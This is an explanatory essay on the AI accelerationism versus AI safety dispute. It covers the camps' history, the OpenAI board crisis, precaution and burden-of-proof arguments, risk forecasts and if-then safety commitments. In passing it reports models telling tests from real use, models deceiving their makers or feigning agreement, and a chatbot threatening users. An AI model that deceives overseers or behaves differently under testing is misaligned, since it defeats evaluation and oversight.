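# AI accelerationists and AI safety advocates: the dispute over capability growth and early action

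## Who the two camps are and what divides them

AI accelerationists and the AI safety community disagree over how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence and whether governments should step in before there is proof of serious harm. Their public argument has been loud since 2023, and most of it is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Accelerationists hold that faster AI development does more good than harm, and they oppose rules that would slow it. The AI safety community consists of researchers and advocates who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Many of them also worry about existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects.

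The press often calls the two camps "doomers" and "boosters". More polite terms such as "AI safety" are hardly clearer. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared the term to "election integrity", a cause everyone claims to support but defines differently.

### How the camps formed

Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces both camps to the Extropians, a small circle of technology enthusiasts on a mid-1990s mailing list who wanted to hasten the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. (Justen works at a journalism centre that takes money from a large funder of AI safety work, and discloses this.) The list's members included Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is now the best-known advocate of stopping AI development altogether. In 1998 Yudkowsky declared that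 "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" was, for the time being, the meaning of life. By 2001 he was trying to work out how to design a benevolent AI, but he never found an answer that satisfied him.

The two outlooks remained closely linked for years afterwards, and fear of AI helped create at least two of the companies that now build the most powerful systems. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who within weeks gave the company its first major investment. According to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), Elon Musk and others backed OpenAI, founded in 2015, partly because they did not trust Google with the technology. In 2021 seven senior OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, reportedly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly.

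The dispute became public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. That month, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not quickly agree to one. Laboratories were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols under which any system would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that places the burden of proof on the developer. The letter drew 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was among those who signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the institute he founded. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon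 Valley* (2023) pointed out that week that the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed.

Two months later, several of those absentees signed a warning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) carried a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it alongside Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. Meta's leaders did not sign it. The sentence did not call for a pause or any other specific action, which made it much easier for the head of an AI company to sign.

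In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, had already announced the opposing movement, "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and calculation. Much of the AI safety community's money and staff came from effective altruism.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, beff bases the founding argument for e/acc on thermodynamics. In this view, matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and use it up, and arrangements that do this better become more probable. Life is one such arrangement, intelligence is a faster one, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that works at the scale of a civilisation. Markets adapt because they contain many competing variants, and regulators suppress that variety with rules based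 on a crude model of a system they can only partly observe. beff concludes that people should leave new technology to the market and help the process along.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what the universe favours to what people ought to want. A reader commenting on the post illustrated this by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the will of the universe is to return her nutrients to the soil. The claim about regulators does not depend on the physics, however, and has spread much more widely.

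It reappears, by way of the economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which made accelerationism respectable among investors. Marc Andreessen, who runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, put @BasedBeffJezos at the head of its list of "patron saints" and wrote that humanity is "poised for an intelligence takeoff". His main argument about AI is that it will cure diseases and prevent accidents, so any slowing of it kills the people it would have saved. He called such deaths "a form of murder". He also listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names of what he considered a sixty-year campaign against technology, grouping together as enemies people who barely speak to one another.

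### The OpenAI board crisis

A month after the manifesto, on 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive. This became the most famous episode in the dispute between the two camps. Altman returned within five days, with a reconstituted board, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Those figures come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report.

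Many people took Altman's dismissal for a battle between doomers and accelerationists. Prospect used the crisis to introduce its readers to the two camps, and placed the doomers on the board. As late as September 2026, eNCA carried a news-agency guide that called the episode a coup "led by safety-focused colleagues". Three days after the dismissal, Fortune (2023) had reported a leading guess that the board feared Altman was moving too quickly. The same article quoted a company statement to staff denying that safety practices had been the reason.

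The testimony since then mostly contradicts that guess. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, wrote on leaving the board that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Robison, 2023). The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair and found that the decision came from a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development, according to OpenAI's published summary. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's summary of a review of itself is modest evidence. Toner's denial is stronger evidence, since she had lost the fight and had no reason to flatter Altman.

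Safety was also part of the quarrel, however. By Toner's later account in Fortune (2024), all four directors had concluded after years of excuses that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". The conflict peaked after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that in May 2024 former directors argued that safety concerns had made the dismissal necessary, and that the new board disputed this. Two years later Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

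The accounts are consistent if the directors' complaint was that they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety procedures. A board can want truthful reports about safety reviews without wanting slower research. The people involved do not fit into two camps either. Altman had signed the extinction statement six months before the crisis. Murati had taken complaints about him to the board, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had told him he was fired. Both then signed the staff letter demanding his return, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine's digest of Karen Hao's book on the company. Still, the phrase "effective accelerationism" began to enter the mainstream around the time of the crisis, as the critic Molly White observed in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*.

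### Two questions under one label

The labels combine two questions that have little to do with each other. The first is the factual question of whether AI capabilities are rising fast. Capability here means what an AI system can do when someone tests it. It is separate from diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms and society, and a system may be very capable long before many people use it well. Those who expect the steepest rise in capabilities usually have in mind recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

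The other question is whether governments should act before anyone has shown serious harm. People who answer yes often appeal to the precautionary principle, the view that lack of proof is no reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible harm. People who answer no tend to favour permissionless innovation, under which the law allows new technology by default and restricts it only once harm has appeared. The evidence dilemma is that a government that acts on weak evidence may act needlessly, while one that waits for strong evidence may act too late.

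Whether people expect AI capabilities to grow rapidly does not determine whether they want to constrain AI, and well-known people hold all four combinations of views. Nate Soares, co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity, The Public's Radio reported. Andreessen also expects a takeoff but opposes any restraints. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, call artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities) a speculative assumption that has come to be treated as a premise, but they still want binding accountability. They also cite Peter Thiel, who holds the fourth position. He has argued that technology, including AI, is stagnating, and his greatest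 fear is a world government that would constrain it further.

| | Act before proof of serious harm | Do not restrict without such proof |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects fast capability growth** | Yoshua Bengio, who signed the pause letter, as Mila announced; Nate Soares, in the report by The Public's Radio | Marc Andreessen, who expects a takeoff and wants to "jettison" the precautionary principle, in the manifesto by Andreessen |
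| **Doubts fast capability growth** | Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, who want guardrails and rights assessments now, in the position paper by Müller and Spielkamp | Peter Thiel, as Müller and Spielkamp summarise his views |

Soares and Andreessen share a row in the table because both expect rapid progress, but they are near opposite ends of the dispute. That expectation raises the stakes for both of them. Andreessen thinks each month of delay means more deaths, while Soares thinks each month of progress leaves less time to prepare. They disagree about whether people will stay in control of very capable machines, which the table doesn't show. Andreessen writes that humans "will always be the masters of technology". Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, holds a similar but more measured view. In a debate with Bengio, he agreed that human-level AI is coming and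 then said, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it" (*Can Humanity Survive AI*). So better measurements of capability could move people from one row to the other without resolving the policy dispute.

The people in the lower row don't all fit it neatly. Müller and Spielkamp would say that the evidence for acting already exists, since biased systems, mistreated data workers and data centres' heavy water use are harms on record. They belong in the left-hand column because they also want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future" and assessments of a system's effect on fundamental rights. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who describe AI as a "normal technology" on the scale of electricity or the internet, also belong at least partly in the row. By Justen's account, their essay became the standard reference point for others' views, though nobody has built a movement on it. Thiel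 was an early investor in DeepMind, and eNCA describes the leading accelerationists as his philosophical allies, so he can evidently belong to that circle while believing that there is hardly any acceleration.

### Where two camps are too few

Journalists mapping the dispute keep finding more than two sides. eNCA's guide adds a "cautious middle" of large companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which talk about safety while working to keep regulation light. In an NPR guide published the same month, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue (2026) denies that there are two opposing sides and describes "a range of competing voices and ideologies". The guide's illustration puts Amodei and Hinton next to David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became the White House's AI adviser; the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon; and the researchers Timnit Gebru and Fei-Fei Li.

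The safety community is most deeply split over whether its members should be building the technology. In 2025 Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, divided the community into people who would race to superintelligence safely and people who would not race. The first group reasons that market competition or China makes superintelligence (AI that exceeds humans in most domains) inevitable, so careful people should get there first, and it tends to favour voluntary commitments. The second group considers the race itself the danger and wants binding standards like those drug companies face, with no release until independent experts approve. Tegmark observed that the 2023 extinction statement had attracted both groups, and he promoted a new statement that would separate them by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific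 consensus on its safety and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed it. Tegmark offered it to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed.

Some of the people he was sorting objected. One wanted governments to attempt global coordination and safety work to continue in case they failed, a position that fits both groups or neither. An OpenAI employee favoured regulation but feared that banning something so poorly defined would drive development into secrecy. The division does explain why people have such mixed feelings about Anthropic. Justen writes that people close to Yudkowsky see it as one more company advancing a dangerous technology, and a hypocritical one. Others see a careful developer that can do safety research on the strongest models and raise the alarm when it has to. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown has made the two groups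 harder to tell apart.

Accelerationists are also divided among themselves, though this gets less attention. Beff, a self-described post-humanist, expects intelligence to leave biology behind and expresses no regret about it. Andreessen insists that the machines "work for us" and looks forward to a planet of 50 billion people. They agree about regulators but disagree about whether humanity should ultimately remain in charge, the same question that worries the safety community. The American right, where accelerationists now have most of their political influence, is also divided. Bannon distrusts the technology companies and has fought Sacks over whether states may regulate AI.

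Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that the direction of technological progress matters more than its speed. He called his approach "d/acc", with the d standing chiefly for "defensive". He wrote that societies should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as protection against airborne disease, secure software and tools for checking information. They should be much warier of superintelligent AI, whose extinction risk he took seriously. A typical accelerationist could support the first recommendation, and a safety advocate could support the second.

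Researchers in AI ethics, who study bias, labour conditions and other present effects of AI, mostly reject both camps. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) dates the open hostility to the pause letter, which revealed "a nascent, identity-based conflict" between people concerned with existing harms and people concerned with future ones. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later argued that doomers and accelerationists share an intellectual ancestry. Their acronym for it, TESCREAL, covers seven movements from transhumanism to longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions), and the first E stands for extropianism. Their account of this shared origin is sound, as Yudkowsky's own history shows, but it is little evidence of who is right, since people from the same mailing list can reach opposite conclusions and one of them may be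 correct.

Müller and Spielkamp have a more specific complaint about how safety advocates weigh harms. Multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by a nearly endless number of future people gives a product that outweighs any harm to people now alive, however well documented. As long as safety advocates reason in this way, they write, "genuine dialogue remains impossible". The objection applies directly to longtermists. It has less force against someone like Soares, who expects the catastrophe soon and thinks it likely, and so doesn't need to count distant generations to justify his concern. Safety advocates and these critics were also always closer in their practical demands than the tone suggested. The pause letter asked for liability for AI-caused harm, independent audits and watermarks on synthetic content, and the first work in its notes was a paper on the dangers of large language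 models that Gebru co-wrote.

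## The arguments about who must prove harm or safety

The pause letter called for developers to prove that a system was safe, while Andreessen wants critics to prove that it is dangerous before anyone restrains it. Both positions on the burden of proof draw on older arguments that began with chemicals, medicines and the internet.

### The case for waiting

The best-known defender of permissionless innovation is Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who published a book of that name in 2014. His argument has roughly three premises:

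1. Nobody can foresee most uses of a new technology, good or bad, so people have to discover them by trying things.
2. When something goes wrong, courts, customers, engineers and legislators can usually put it right afterwards.
3. Rules written in advance prevent benefits that nobody will notice are missing.

Thierer concludes that anyone who wants to restrict a new technology must first show harm.

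There are good arguments for the third premise. A regulator who approves a harmful medicine will hear from its victims, but people who die waiting for a good one rarely learn that it existed. Delay can also cause harm because of what people use instead. The short essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of nuclear power, whose opponents did not reduce the demand for electricity, so their success led to more use of coal. The essay concludes that standing still has its own risks, but not that faster is better.

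The second premise is harder to defend for AI, because AI could cause harm that leaves people unable to repair it. Thierer accepts that precaution can be right when a harm is probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. So he and the AI safety community disagree largely about whether the harms from advanced AI meet those conditions.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, defends acceleration without denying that AI could kill everyone. He argues that people can predict a policy's near-term effects much better than its effects over centuries. Economists with good data still disagree about what a housing rule will do in twenty years, so nobody can credibly say what an AI policy will do over a billion years. Barnett uses this to argue against the longtermist practice of counting future people when measuring the harm of extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated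 that a civilisation spread through space could support more than 10<sup>23</sup> people.

Barnett also thinks Bostrom's argument suits asteroids better than AI. A large enough asteroid would end intelligent life on Earth, whereas AI systems that had destroyed humanity would presumably carry on and might settle space themselves. Barnett would still call that an absolute disaster, but for the eight billion people now alive. He therefore weighs it against the lives faster medical progress could save. He would accept a one-year delay if it cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by only one point.

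The arithmetic supports him in both cases. One percentage point of risk to eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, and he estimates that a decade's delay would mean nearly a billion deaths. At that rate, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk by more than about 1.25 percentage points. But his figure is too high. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so even if AI prevented every death, the threshold would be about 0.75 points per year of delay. If AI prevented one death in ten, the threshold would be 0.075 points, and a fairly small reduction in risk would justify waiting.

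The claim about prediction doesn't settle the matter either. Human extinction within a few decades would be a near-term effect, and nobody has more experience of AI curing old age than of AI taking over. Barnett relies on the empirical judgements that extinction is very unlikely and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. To support the second, he points to aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia, which became safer because people used them widely, saw them fail and fixed them. These examples are good evidence about failures that people survive. They also support a steady rollout more than a fast one, since people need time to notice each fault.

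### Whether the risk has a usable probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Forecasters must therefore be able to justify a forecast to a sceptic if it is to guide a policy that limits freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can do this for the probability of human extinction by AI.

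A car insurer can justify a forecast by counting past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate how often huge asteroids strike by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because they understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and how governments respond to it, so the lack of data gives no more reason for reassurance than for alarm. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction. But that line would describe today's systems, not the future ones people fear.

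Forecasters have no past cases or theory to work from, only their judgement, and their estimates differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting on other questions, was 0.38 per cent.

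Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to estimate how many forecasts it would take to tell from those records whom to believe. Forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, except that G never goes below 1 per cent. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G errs on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. If ε is G's floor of 0.01, the gap between their average scores under the logarithmic scoring rule is of the order of ε². Chance variation in an average of N scores shrinks as 1/√N, so it takes about 1/ε<sup>4</sup> forecasts, or a hundred million, to see that F is better. Under the Brier score, which measures squared error, the gap is nearer ε³, and it takes about 1/ε<sup>6</sup> forecasts, or a trillion.

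Those totals are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic rule. If all the events had true probabilities below 1 per cent, roughly a thousand would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate their case when they call the error undetectable. Their point still holds in practice, because nobody has a thousand settled questions that resemble human extinction.

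Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that numerical forecasts make people accountable, since others can check who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree about forecasts of AI milestones and reject only forecasts of extinction. One of their readers raised a more damaging objection, asking how they can know that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk, as they write, if nobody can estimate that risk.

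Narayanan and Kapoor address the asymmetry in a footnote, where they say that safety advocates must defend their high risk estimates because they use them to justify limits on freedom. This position is coherent, but it depends on a view of what governments may do to their citizens. Someone who thinks a government's first duty is to keep its citizens alive could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about forecasting and still put the burden of proof on developers.

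### The case for acting early

The precautionary principle has a weak form and a strong form. Governments adopted the weak form for environmental damage in the 1992 Rio Declaration, and limited it to cost-effective measures. It rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction but doesn't specify how much action is right. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and environmental campaigners issued in 1998, went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that a strong principle, applied consistently, forbids everything, because regulating and not regulating both carry risks that nobody can rule out. His objection succeeds against the strong form as a universal rule but barely applies to the weak form.

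For AI, the argument usually runs as follows:

1. Some of the harms that advanced AI could cause would be irreversible.
2. Clear evidence of those harms may come only when it is too late to prevent them.
3. A technology becomes harder to control as people come to depend on it.

The third premise comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology who described a dilemma in 1980. People can steer a technology easily while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded in their lives that changing it is slow and expensive. Openly released AI models are an extreme case because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can recall them. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse, which is not the same as restricting every new technology early.

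Safety advocates often point out that other industries already have to show safety first. Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. Aircraft makers need a certificate for each new design before it carries passengers. But both industries know how to produce this proof. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours. Strictly requiring proof of safety would therefore amount to a ban on new frontier models until the science improves. People who want to stop the race would welcome that, but those who want only careful development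 need a standard that a careful developer could meet.

### How probable a catastrophe has to be

Suppose that early action would sacrifice 3 units of value, that a catastrophe would destroy 1,000, and that early action would avert a fifth of that loss, or 200. Acting is then worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. Someone who puts the probability at 2 per cent expects early action to save 4 units and acts, while someone who puts it at 0.2 per cent expects it to save only 0.4 and waits. They may agree about the size of every loss and both reason correctly. The two medians in the forecasting tournament, 3 and 0.38 per cent, would also fall on opposite sides of the 1.5 per cent threshold.

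A government that accepts the other figures but waits is acting as if the probability were below 1.5 per cent, even if it declines to name one. The other figures are also disputable. If early action averted only a fiftieth of the loss, the threshold would rise to 15 per cent. Early action might avert nothing if careful companies slowed down and careless ones overtook them. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrated this worry by asking, with admittedly made-up dates, whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

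Suppose the government can wait for a warning and then act, again for 3 units, instead of having to act now or never. If warnings are completely reliable and late action works as well as early action, waiting is worth p × (200 − 3). At 2 per cent that is 3.94 units, while acting at once is worth only 1 unit after subtracting the 3 units spent. Even the more worried person should wait, because there is a 98 per cent chance that there will be no danger and the government will save its 3 units.

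Irreversibility reduces the value of waiting. If some of the damage is already permanent when the warning comes, late action averts a smaller loss, L, and acting now is better when p is above 3/(203 − L). With L at 100, the threshold is 2.9 per cent. If there is also only a 50 per cent chance that the warning comes in time, the threshold falls to just under 2 per cent, and the person who says 2 per cent should then act now, by a narrow margin.

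Rules can be irreversible too. If the government can instead repeal its early rule once it learns there is no danger, it gives up 1 unit at the start and the other 2 only if the danger is real. With reliable warnings and L at 100, the threshold then drops from 2.9 to 1 per cent.

| What the government can expect | Act now if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| No chance to learn by waiting | 1.5% |
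| Reliable warning, late action fully effective | Never worth it |
| Reliable warning, late action half as effective | 2.9% |
| Warning in time half the time, late action half as effective | 2.0% |
| Reliable warning, late action half as effective, early rule repealable | 1.0% |

Economists' models of optimal delay are more detailed versions of the same comparison. Even in the simple version, two people who assign the same probability can reasonably disagree if one expects a timely warning and the other doesn't.

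### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". They write that AI systems change quickly, while evidence about new risks and what reduces them emerges slowly. In their view, acting too early can entrench ineffective or even harmful measures. Their report, published in February 2026, is the second in a series that governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. It covers evidence published before December 2025 and makes no policy recommendations.

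They trace the dilemma to two causes. The first is that researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and pre-release tests poorly predict how it will behave in use. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. The second is that developers keep much of the evidence to themselves, including what data they trained on, what went wrong during development and how their internal models performed. Competition and slow legislatures make it harder to act even on good evidence.

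Rules based on how much computing power a developer used in training show how early action can go wrong. They made sense while developers improved models mainly by training larger ones. Developers have since made large gains by letting models use more computing power while answering, which these rules don't count. But because companies hold so much of the evidence, a government that only waits may learn very little.

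Contributors to the 2026 edition include Bengio, who signed the pause letter, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose restrictions on AI development. They also include Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who have argued publicly about how much evidence a government needs.

### What "evidence-based" policy asks for

Calls for "evidence-based AI policy" multiplied in 2024. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, argued that governments should leave existing rules alone until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. California Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing an AI safety bill. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors took a more qualified position, writing that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy".

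In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that a high standard of evidence favours delay because the gaps in the evidence aren't random. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers advise firms not to put hazards in writing, since a plaintiff may later find the document. Researchers study easily measured harms more than diffuse ones. A new kind of disaster also leaves no record until it happens, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before it exploded.

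Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They argue that weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce evidence. They list fifteen process measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the fifteen fully in place and the United States had one, its AI safety institute.

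The worked example shows why such measures might appeal to both sides. In the case where late action averts 100 units and a warning comes in time half the time, a reporting rule might raise that to nine times in ten. The rule would be worth up to 0.08 units to the person who puts the risk at 0.2 per cent and up to 0.75 units to the person who puts it at 2 per cent. With the rule in place, the second person would rather wait than act at once. Both should support the rule if its burden is 0.05 units.

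Casper and colleagues are less persuasive when they compare calls for more evidence about AI to those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which demanded further research to postpone regulation. They add that five of the seventeen people who wrote the Bommasani article had industry affiliations that it did not list, including a vice-president at Meta and founders of several AI companies. Readers should have known that, but it doesn't make the article's argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is also inexact. By 1965 the industry was casting doubt on strong medical evidence that smoking was killing people, whereas evidence for the worst risks from AI still comes mostly from laboratory experiments, models and theory.

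Accelerationists can also reasonably doubt that process rules are as harmless as their supporters suggest. One of the fifteen measures would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would pressure companies to change what they do. Casper and colleagues accept that information from such measures might lead to stricter rules later, but they say it would do so by persuading people, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information.

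The two groups of researchers never disagreed much. Bommasani and co-authors had also called for a registry and incident reporting in 2024, although Casper and colleagues complain that these proposals gave regulators no particular role. In 2025, Bommasani and co-authors, including Narayanan, argued in *Science* that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as follow it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers, also supports evidence-generating reporting by frontier developers. However, reporting alone doesn't settle how a government should act on the results.

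### If-then commitments

The main proposed compromise is for developers to commit in advance to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay if those protections aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger is a model whose advice could give a malicious novice a substantial chance, say over 10 per cent, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He has in mind someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If a model can do this, its developer may release it only in a form from which determined users would reliably fail to get such help. The developer must also store the weights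 where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer who cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

People can agree to this without agreeing on a probability. Those who expect the capability soon will expect the protections soon, and those who think it will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than testing. Companies took up the idea quickly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first such framework, promising to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Eleven other companies followed, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a clause in which G42, an Emirati company, also promises to pause further development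 of a model if it can't reach the required level of security.

It has been much harder to tell when a model has met a trigger. The ideal test would be to give novices a model and see whether they could build a weapon, but nobody can do this responsibly. Testers can use a harmless substitute in a laboratory, but that is slow and expensive, so they mostly ask models questions about biology and chemistry. A poor score suggests that the model is safe, but a good score is only weak evidence that it is dangerous. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of these quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, though the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous. Such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

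The commitment therefore leaves open who must prove harm or safety. In 2025 several developers added safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that their new models had crossed a threshold. They treated the failure to prove safety as the trigger. Another developer could have signed the same commitment and added no safeguards until there was proof of danger. Quantitative thresholds would leave less room for interpretation, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the thresholds as still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Bengio and colleagues likewise find that company frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power.

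Voluntary commitments are also easy to rewrite. In February 2026 Anthropic separated the protections it would adopt regardless of its competitors from those it thought the whole industry needed, and replaced some firm commitments with public goals that it would grade itself on. The company gave three reasons: ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher safety levels that no company could easily reach alone. For the last, it cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently.

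People still dispute what Anthropic had promised. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the commitments to work by building support for regulation. His 2024 paper partly supports this. In it, he warned that voluntary commitments won't stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he suggested an escape clause for a developer whose less careful rivals are close to overtaking it. But Anthropic's original policy contained a promise to pause, and outsiders could reasonably believe it. Such a promise gives them little assurance if the company can rewrite it when it gets close to having to pause.

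Some safety advocates would reject even an enforceable version. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposes an international treaty of this kind, and one objection raised in the discussion of it is that countries would race to the brink and hope they could stop there. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that developers have already passed the point where they would once have agreed to stop. It suggests that in 2020 people might have written that development should pause if a model seemed to deceive its makers or feign agreement with their aims. Models have since done so, or nearly so, and development has continued. This is a guess about promises that nobody made, but it points to a real weakness in such commitments, which is that people can get used to a warning sign by the time they see it.

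Accelerationists worry instead that a developer will hold back a useful model because of a danger that never materialises. The Carnegie Endowment's paper concedes that it is hard to know in advance whether a risk outweighs the benefits, and that the framework fits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. Karnofsky also thought in 2024 that it was too early for governments to require particular commitments. He hoped companies would spend a couple of years finding out which ones worked, and regulators would then enforce those. That plan depends on capabilities rising slowly enough for testing and law to keep up.

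## Formal models of when slowing down pays

The worked example in the previous section used assumed figures for the losses early action causes and the harm it averts. Some economists and philosophers have tried to derive these figures from more familiar quantities, such as the value of a year of life, the death rate and the pace of safety research. Their models produce very different results, mostly because of a few assumptions.

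### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, treats AI as a machine that society can run for as many years as it chooses. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e<sup>gT</sup>, and humanity has survived with probability e<sup>−δT</sup>. Society picks the T that maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the wellbeing that survivors get from their consumption. It should stop when

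v = g/δ

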